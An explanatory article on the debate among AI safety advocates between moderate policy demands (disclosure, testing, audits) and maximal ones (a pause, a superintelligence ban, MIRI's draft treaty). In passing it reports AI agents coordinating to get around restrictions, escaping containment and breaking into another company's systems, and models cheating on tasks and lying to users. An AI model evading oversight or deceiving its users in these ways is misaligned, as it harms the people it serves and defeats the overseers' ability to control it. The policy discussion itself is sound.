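# Moderate and maximal demands in AI safety advocacy

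## What advocates ask for and how the disagreement began

Many people who work on AI safety think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They disagree about what to ask governments to do. Some make moderate demands for incremental rules that let AI development go on, such as published safety plans, testing and incident reports. Others make maximal demands for a pause in development, a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) or a treaty that halts the work worldwide.

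Two American texts show the distance between moderate and maximal demands. California enacted the first, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Each company sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own remedies, and the law does not limit how capable a model may become. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called this a "light-touch approach".

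Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the second text, which is not law, in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, describes a complete ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. A person who tried could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. California's legislators assumed that companies would go on building more powerful systems and wanted to know how, while Sanders and Casar want to stop them.

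### The demands in order

Between these two lies a range of other requests. The table runs roughly from the least restrictive to the most.

| Demand | What a company could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Keep its safety plan and risk assessments to itself |
| Incident reporting | Stay silent about a serious accident or a loss of control |
| Mandatory testing | Release a powerful model without testing it for named dangers |
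| Independent audits | Be the only judge of whether it followed its own plan |
| Licensing | Release a model without the government's permission |
| Conditional pause | Carry on after a model crosses a stated danger line without matching safeguards |
| Pacing | Improve its models as fast as it is able to |
| Unconditional pause | Train anything more advanced until the pause ends |
| Ban | Ever build a system above a defined level of ability |
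| Treaty | Escape a pause or ban by moving the work to another country |

Everything from disclosure to licensing counts as a moderate demand, because it allows development to continue. The unconditional pause, the ban and the treaty are maximal demands. Conditional pauses and pacing fall in between, and people on both sides claim them as their own.

California already requires disclosure and incident reporting. A developer there must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which advocates usually ask for along with disclosure.

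A test examines an AI model, while an audit examines the company that develops it. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Illinois chose audits in SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, which is the first state law to require them, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to its unredacted documents. The auditor then reports on whether the company complied with the law's requirements for safety plans. A company with a weak plan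 could in principle pass if it followed the plan.

A licence would reverse the default, because the company would have to wait for approval. Amodei comes close to proposing this in his essay. He wants the government to have a power like the Federal Aviation Administration's over aircraft, so that it can block or reverse the release of an AI model that fails safety standards.

A conditional pause begins only if a model meets a stated test, so it may never begin. Several companies have voluntarily promised something similar. An unconditional pause begins at once, though it may have a condition for ending. Sanders and Casar, for example, would stop advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. Pacing means slowing down by agreement while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that he does not mean a halt.

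A ban on superintelligence is the hardest demand to place, because it may restrict companies less than a six-month pause would. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, makes this point in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, which discusses a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. The statement did not cover ordinary AI, so anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should expect the prohibition to stop very little for years. It defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would apply much sooner, because it covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so.

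### Loss of control and racing

The stronger demands come from a fear that people will lose control of AI. Engineers train a modern model on large amounts of data and then study what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Their methods for aligning it (making it reliably pursue what people intend) are imperfect, and some researchers quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) think the methods that produced ChatGPT have made alignment harder. A system that planned better than people and had picked up an unintended aim might resist correction. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, links loss of control to abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, according to a summary by Inside Privacy.

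An episode at OpenAI made the worry more concrete in the summer of 2026. More than 1,000 of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban bill's announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei is concerned that a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm.

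People who share the fear still disagree greatly about how large the risk is. Nate Soares co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. Amodei (2026) holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Two people who disagree this much are unlikely to ask governments for the same thing.

Racing, in which each company or country hurries because it fears that the others will get there first, makes the danger harder to deal with. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence while its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails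 in new essay*, reported that when Anthropic delayed the training of a model by six weeks, Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This pressure is the main reason advocates of slowing down turn to governments, which can bind all the companies in a country at once. Because countries race too, some of these advocates also call for a treaty.

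### The Overton window

Arguments about how much to ask for often depend on the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s as a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center, prospective donors had asked why they should fund an institute that could not pass laws instead of political campaigns. Overton answered that politicians can pass only what the public will accept, and that a think tank can change public opinion about what is acceptable.

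Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a line, from the least government interference to the most. At any moment, only part of that line is politically safe. He called this part the "window of political possibilities", and his colleagues renamed it the Overton window after his death in 2003, according to the Mackinac Center (2025). The window moves over time. For example, Prohibition was once federal law in the United States, but almost no politician would propose it today.

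Politicians rarely move the Overton window, according to the Mackinac Center, which calls them "more followers than they are leaders". It says the window shifts mostly through slow changes in a society's values and norms. A few leaders have the rare ability to shift it alone, the center says, but most politicians who step outside it early look out of touch and face a hard re-election.

The ten demands above fit on a line like Overton's, and advocates on both sides reason about where the window lies. Amodei explains the early focus on transparency laws by writing that they "felt like all that was possible". Sanders went well beyond such laws, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Some advocates add that an extreme proposal makes a milder one look reasonable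 by comparison. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. The Mackinac Center's account attributes shifts in the window to persuasion over years or decades, through research, messages that resonate with the public, and coalitions.

### From March 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME the same month that the danger might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre. In May the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October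 2023. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and that September California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the broader forerunner of SB 53. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, California enacted SB 53, the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and New York adopted the RAISE Act. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, and employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence set out voluntary commitments. On November 30 Amodei disclosed Anthropic's training delay and outlined federal legislation. On December 1 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that his plan did not go far enough.

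### Who asks for what

The organisations that write and sponsor state bills are on the moderate side. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three sponsors of SB 53: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported that law and the ones in New York and Illinois. On the maximal side, PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and Stop AI and the British non-profit ControlAI campaign against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute produced the pause letter and the 2025 statement.

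The camps are loose, and many people hold views from both. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the position of the AI Futures Project. The group backs mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators placed inside the companies, but it also wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but signed the 2025 statement, and he favours incremental work without expecting it to be enough. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", yet writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

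### What to ask for and how to campaign

People often confuse the size of a demand with the tactic used to press it. A demand is what an advocate wants a government or company to do, and a tactic is the means of getting it, such as a private meeting with a legislator, an advertisement, a march or a blocked road. To some extent, moderate demands do go with quiet lobbying and maximal ones with protest. For most of its history, the AI safety movement worked from inside companies, government offices and think tanks, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Protests and hunger strikes came later, mostly from people who wanted development to stop. In 2025 Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, directing his protest at the company rather than at any government.

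But groups with maximal demands often use conventional tactics. Sanders and Casar are pursuing a ban through a bill in Congress. PauseAI wants a halt and does not allow its members to break the law. ControlAI pays for videos. A single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own YouTube channel together drew little more than 8,000 in 2025 and 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Outside AI, the British group Insulate Britain did the reverse, blocking major roads to make the very mild demand that homes be insulated.

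The confusion between tactics and demands matters when people argue from evidence. If blocking roads turns the public against a group, that is weak evidence of how voters or legislators would receive a calm proposal for a ban. Similarly, a polite lobbyist may get a friendly reception more because of their manners than because their request is modest.

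## The case for moderate demands

Many people who make moderate demands fear the same catastrophe as the people who want a halt. Some think a halt would be bad policy. Others would welcome one but doubt that any government will order it. Their arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject another. Each depends on some view of how much time is left, how much small measures help and whether policymakers listen.

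### What can pass

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers, while no government has ordered a halt to frontier development. A modest rule that passes can reduce risk this year, so it can do more good than a treaty that never passes. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that a treaty against frontier development, or a moratorium on building data centres, has "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, also dislike both policies on the merits, but they say that anyone who disagrees should still support modest rules while campaigning for more. Taken alone, this argument supports making moderate demands but not dropping maximal ones. Dropping maximal demands makes sense only if they do some harm.

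Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks it does. He wrote *Press Play To Continue* in spring 2026, a week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. The bill drew sympathy from the populist left and right, and Leicht notes that ideas with that kind of support, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law. In a summer 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said more bluntly that nobody will pass a law that crashes the stock market while they are in office.

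If a pause passed, Leicht expects it would be the wrong one. It would need votes from people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and most of those causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so safety advocates would lose when the details were negotiated. Politicians would also want a result before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty takes far longer, so they would pass the domestic part and put off the international part. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, and development would resume where American voters had no say over it. Leicht thinks a partial pause would be worse than none, unlike a partial climate policy, which still cuts some emissions.

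*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, calls Leicht's article largely a collection of claims and facts rather than arguments. A comment on the reply points out that the data centre bill already bans the export of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. The ban counts against Leicht's prediction that a populist coalition would leave out the parts safety advocates need, at least at the drafting stage. Leicht had already noticed the ban, and answers that supply chains can move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have.

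Moderate demands also have less of an advantage over maximal ones in Washington than in the states. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made a moderate proposal, a federal programme to evaluate advanced models, but Winter and Bullock report that people treated it as a messaging bill with no serious chance of passing. Narrower bills do better. The Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* (2025) cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against intimate images published without consent, as proof that Congress can agree on a specific harm. The paper criticises the hope for one comprehensive AI law rather than calls for a pause, but its reasoning also applies to a pause, since people go unprotected while they wait for the larger measure.

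This case assumes that the small measures reduce risk by a worthwhile amount, and some of the people best placed to judge have become less sure that they do. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. They still wanted state, federal and international action, but they turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

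The claim that a halt cannot pass is also a forecast, and the politics have been changing. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". But most of that momentum was inside the companies. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that by mid-September President Trump had indicated he was not interested in pacing, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and Beijing had dismissed the idea.

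### Facts and trained officials

The second argument for moderate demands is that even someone who expects to need a halt should begin with reporting and testing rules. To stop AI development, a government would need to know who was training which systems and have staff who could understand that information. Few governments have either, but on this argument the rules supply both.

Winter and Bullock develop this into a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. The case has four premises:

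- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what dangers it will bring or which remedies will work.
- A technology with such military importance will end up under some government oversight whatever anyone prefers.
- Building a competent regulator takes years.

If all four hold, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have started too late, and it will probably regulate in a panic.

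They would have companies send sensitive details to a federal agency and publish the rest, so that academics and campaigners could examine it. The agency would get better at handling sensitive material with practice. They would then add audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it, while the Illinois audits check only compliance. They would also protect whistleblowers more widely than California's SB 53, which covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risk, and hire more experts than current rules require, as a reserve. The burden on companies would be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, they write, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The cost to taxpayers could be large, but they think that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95 percent chance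 of being useless would be worth paying for.

Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht for ChinaTalk, observed that an administration publicly committed to doing nothing about AI had intervened in an "incredibly intrusive" way once it became clear how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find security flaws. Leicht replied that this was in some ways logical, because officials had built up no expertise or mild options beforehand and so overreacted to the first danger that got their attention. He also thinks they built the wrong safeguard. Early access to a hacking model lets defenders repair their software before the public release, but early access to a model that designs pathogens would not help in the same way, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against everything it might produce.

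Later that summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed that AI agents had escaped their containment. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs American policy at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that voluntary reports were not enough. According to the institute's own account (LawAI, 2026), Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate serious cases, more visibility into the models companies use internally, and a response plan, all before the next major incident. These are still moderate demands, though the deadline is much tighter than the one in *Radical Optionality*.

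The premise about lead times both supports and weakens the argument. If a regulator takes five years to build and dangerous systems arrive in two, its officials will be only half trained when they are needed. The strategy suits a world where transformative AI is close enough to justify the expense but far enough away to leave time for hiring. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough. Preparation can also be undone, as when the Biden reporting rule was dropped after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. And information reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, so the argument depends on policymakers listening to their own experts when following their advice is difficult.

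### Demands that can change

Leicht's best-known contribution, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues against trying to create a popular movement for AI safety, as PauseAI and others were then doing. Its main reason is that a movement can't abandon an outdated demand without turning on itself. People join a movement out of loyalty to a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they judge its success by whether it wins those demands. A leader who then changes the demands looks like a traitor, and the movement splits or its members start fighting each other. A small group of specialists, by contrast, can drop a proposal and write a better one the next day.

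Leicht says AI safety needs people who can keep changing their proposals, because nobody yet knows which rules will matter. He gives two examples of demands that would have left a movement built on them with an unworkable position by 2025. One is a pause at the level of GPT-4, the model named in the 2023 pause letter. The other is a rule that applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A computing threshold works as a rough measure of danger only while more training reliably makes models more capable and other ways of improving them matter little. Developers have since found ways to improve a model after its main training, and to get better answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. A threshold that counts only training operations does not cover the gains from this longer computing.

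Other movements can correct course because they can measure their results. In Leicht's example, road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and point to road deaths each time. Extinction risk has no comparable measure. A law that reduced it would look much like a law that did nothing, so leaders would struggle to persuade followers that a change of demand was progress. Leicht expects the movement to drift towards whatever its members already care about, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies. He thinks transparency rules are more useful but too dull to draw large protests.

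Moderate laws that contain fixed numbers can become outdated too. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock think this would have made the law more or less obsolete, and correcting it would have taken a new bill. SB 53 also relies on a fixed computing threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition as needed. Earlier versions of SB 1047 did something like that, and Winter and Bullock suspect that legislators added the cost figure to reassure start-ups. A ban that defines superintelligence by what it can do would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to measure ability.

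The incidents of 2026 strengthened the claim that nobody knows which rules will matter. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the summer's cyberattacks came from models that companies were still developing and testing. Rules about what a company may release would not have applied to those models. Leicht worries that hurried rules on public release could even make things worse by encouraging companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders see less.

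*Press Play To Continue* proposes a staged alternative. Governments would first require transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then build a supervised market for independent assessment, and only then choose narrow interventions to fix the problems the assessors found. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* similarly recommends policies that keep options open and do well under many forecasts of AI progress.

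Uncertainty can equally be a reason to stop, since waiting looks prudent when nobody knows how dangerous the next model is and the worst outcome is permanent. Winter and Bullock call this reasoning theoretically sound but doubt that it settles the policy question. They argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They admit that this rule is almost as rough as the precautionary principle, and it does little to reassure someone who thinks AI is the exception. The staged plan also depends on having time for a second and third stage, and on legislators who have passed one AI law coming back to improve it.

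### Credibility with officials

Officials have little time and many petitioners, and they stop listening to people they consider unserious. On this view, an advocate who asks for a worldwide halt loses goodwill that could have helped pass an audit law, and also makes officials less willing to listen to other advocates.

Leicht gives two versions of the worry, the first of which is guilt by association. Few people outside a small circle of experts know the arguments for AI safety in detail, so an official may first learn about the subject from a noisy protest. Opponents will quote the most extreme thing anyone has said, and shared funders make it easy to link a cautious think tank to a march. He points to the damage to the field after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who had been one of its donors. Research on other movements suggests that a radical wing can help moderates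 when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could maintain that distinction.

The second version concerns public support that already exists. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because senators believed it was genuine. He argues that politicians don't care much about 5,000 activists themselves, but see them as a sign of what many more voters feel. Once politicians learn that a foundation paid to organise the activists, they no longer see them as evidence of wider opinion, and may start to discount spontaneous support too. He prefers narrow groups with their own constituency, such as Encode, which speaks for young people and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

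Much of this is an objection to a tactic. Paying to organise a movement could look fake whether the movement asked for a pause or for incident reports, and a private briefing in favour of a ban would not need a movement. The remaining objection to maximal demands themselves is the claim that officials will think less of anyone who makes them.

ControlAI disputes the claim that talking openly about extinction puts politicians off. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that people warned the group about the downside of doing so and advised it to stick to current issues. It went ahead, using cold emails to reach politicians. In little more than a year, Alfour writes, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. That level of support is hard to reconcile with the claim.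 But backing a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a lawmaker than voting for a ban, and the count does not show whether other groups had a harder time afterwards. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, a few months after the data centre bill had put a pause on the front pages, so any damage to moderate groups was not enough to stop that law.

The argument is strongest if policymakers listen to moderates and there will be many more bills on which moderates can use policymakers' trust. If only one or two chances remain before AI becomes dangerous, saving credibility for later makes less sense.

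### Keeping one's beliefs accurate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offers a different kind of reason, based on how the work affects the person doing it. He calls people "radicals" if they campaign for costly restrictions on AI development, and "moderates" if they look for measures that AI companies could adopt on a small safety budget. He considers himself a moderate.

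A moderate of this kind spends the day trying to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. If a step in his reasoning is weak, they attack it, and he has to fix it or change his mind. Because he asks for something specific, he can see whether they do it. A radical's audience is mostly politicians and the public, who know less and have little time, so the radical is rewarded for being striking and confident, and mistakes go uncorrected. Shlegeris says this effect is large, and that people who work on radical change often seem to him to think carelessly and repeat slogans too readily. As a sign that his own approach works, he cites AI companies' research on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned.

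He had not settled on an overall view, he was enthusiastic about many radical projects, and he agreed that moderates can become too friendly with AI companies. He also wrote that an advantage in forming accurate beliefs does not show that the moderate strategy is right. He was writing mainly about requests to companies, but he thinks people who seek small changes from government get many of the same benefits, provided the officials they deal with know their subject. He says most policymakers are poorly informed about AI, so an advocate of disclosure laws may be corrected less than Redwood is.

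Yudkowsky replied that respected moderates had endorsed forecasts he considers absurd in retrospect, including one from 2020 with a median date of about 2050 for AI that could transform the world. He thinks moderates drift towards whatever sounds reasonable to their friends. Others answered that he was attacking moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris had defended a moderate way of working, and that people can hold alarming beliefs while asking for small changes. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning research objected that the post did not match their experience.

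Two further objections in the same discussion are stronger. One commenter compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Physicists also get excellent feedback, but that is no reason for people worried about AI to study physics. Measures that require few resources may be easier to think about clearly because they matter less. Another commenter observed that the corrections come from people at AI companies, so the moderate also learns which assumptions those people take for granted and which limits they regard as fixed. Someone could learn to predict very accurately what a company will accept and still be wrong about whether it is enough. Shlegeris can quickly learn from the feedback he values whether a measure is sound and whether a company will adopt it, but he would learn whether it prevents a catastrophe much later, if at all.

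### Leicht's position after the incidents of 2026

Shlegeris wrote before the containment failures of 2026. Leicht has commented on them repeatedly and has become more open to slowing AI development, though not to stopping it. In the spring he opposed a pause outright. By the summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, he told ChinaTalk that there was a "good version" of the idea, a small, coordinated slowdown in which companies move some computing power from training new models to running and spreading the ones they have. He still called an indefinite pause a really bad idea, partly because he thought it would freeze the field in which the United States leads while Chinese firms caught up in chip-making. He also argued that a fair treaty would have to cover Chinese industrial policy, which is extremely hard to verify. He remained wary of using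 public alarm to get safety laws passed, because he thinks good safety policy is too intricate to be made that way.

In September, Leicht and his co-author Scott Singer discussed what an agreed slowdown would take. Leicht said safety measures kept failing and incidents inside the companies were accumulating. He said the companies would first have to agree on what counts as slow, and then on how to check that everyone complies, perhaps with independent evaluators working inside each one. Government would have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation, bind any company that refused to join, and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries. Singer said the science of verifying such promises is still at an early stage.

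## The case for demanding a halt

Much of the moderate case rests on comparing a small measure that can pass with a large one that cannot. People who want a halt think this comparison ignores whether the small measure would prevent a catastrophe. They argue that if superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, a law that lets companies keep building it would have the same outcome as no law.

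### Why reporting would not be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000 that did mostly technical research until it turned towards policy in 2023, has worked out this argument from sufficiency in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that engineers train AI models instead of programming them. Nobody can look at the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a model and tell why it made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers also keep failing at easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving answers that companies try to block, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to their users. Harder problems will probably appear only once a system is so powerful that people could not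 recover from a mistake, so developers could not learn to solve them by trial and error.

If a government required disclosure, tests or a licence, officials would learn more about the danger, but that would not give anyone a method for making the system safe. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, a licensing agency with an honest standard would have to refuse every application for a superintelligent system, which would amount to a halt.

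They add that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

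But the lower figure weakens the other half of the argument, that moderate rules change nothing. If the risk is 10 percent, there must be many ways for things to go well, and better testing or faster incident reports might make some of them more likely. Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 8 would be a large achievement. So advocates of a halt can argue that the risk is intolerable at almost any estimate, but they need MIRI's much higher one to argue that moderate rules would make no difference.

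AI companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and that building stronger ones means taking the risk the research was supposed to remove. The early systems might also be misaligned. They accept that the plan could work, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

### An off switch for AI

MIRI set out its wider strategy in May 2025 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The paper compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each, based on Barnett and Scher's own judgement.

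| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the national project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. In the sabotage scenario, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. Light-touch regulation resembles the present, but Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it could last. They expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies, and companies to release powerful models that anyone can download and misuse.

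The off switch is the equipment, law and institutions that would let countries stop AI development together. Barnett and Scher separate building the switch from using it, and think that building it should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt that a halt is necessary. The proposal is close to the radical optionality of Winter and Bullock, who also want governments to prepare for decisions they may never take. Unlike them, MIRI expects to need the switch and wants it to work across borders from the start. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy, since somebody would still have to use the time to make AI safe.

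### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium based on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's fifteen-article version followed in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body would do the daily work.

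The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. California's SB 53 starts to apply at a hundred times that level, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. For a new run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

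To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. A hidden cluster of that size, working efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in under three hours.

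Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras and power readings, and would rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's description of it. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs the chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

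The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could build it without breaking the limit. Members would therefore ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips, but allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff.

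Countries would use satellites and intelligence services to look for cheating, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. That approval must be unanimous, so as the text stands the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. To compensate, both countries would run their own verification efforts with full access to the technical body's data.

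An accused country would have five days to explain itself. The council could then impose more monitoring, take away its chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and could still face attack.

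The halt would have no end date and might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once alignment researchers had been successful for years and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

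The draft says the political will for all this does not exist, and it sketches a gradual route in six stages. The route begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration and some voluntary transparency, then adds confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The limits take effect only in the fourth stage. Even MIRI's plan therefore includes reporting, as preparation for a halt.

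The slow route is hard to reconcile with the authors' warning that delay makes the agreement weaker. They judged the agreement sufficient if governments adopted it straight away. It controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement signed now might also have to police what people do with existing models, which the authors expect to be more invasive and harder to verify.

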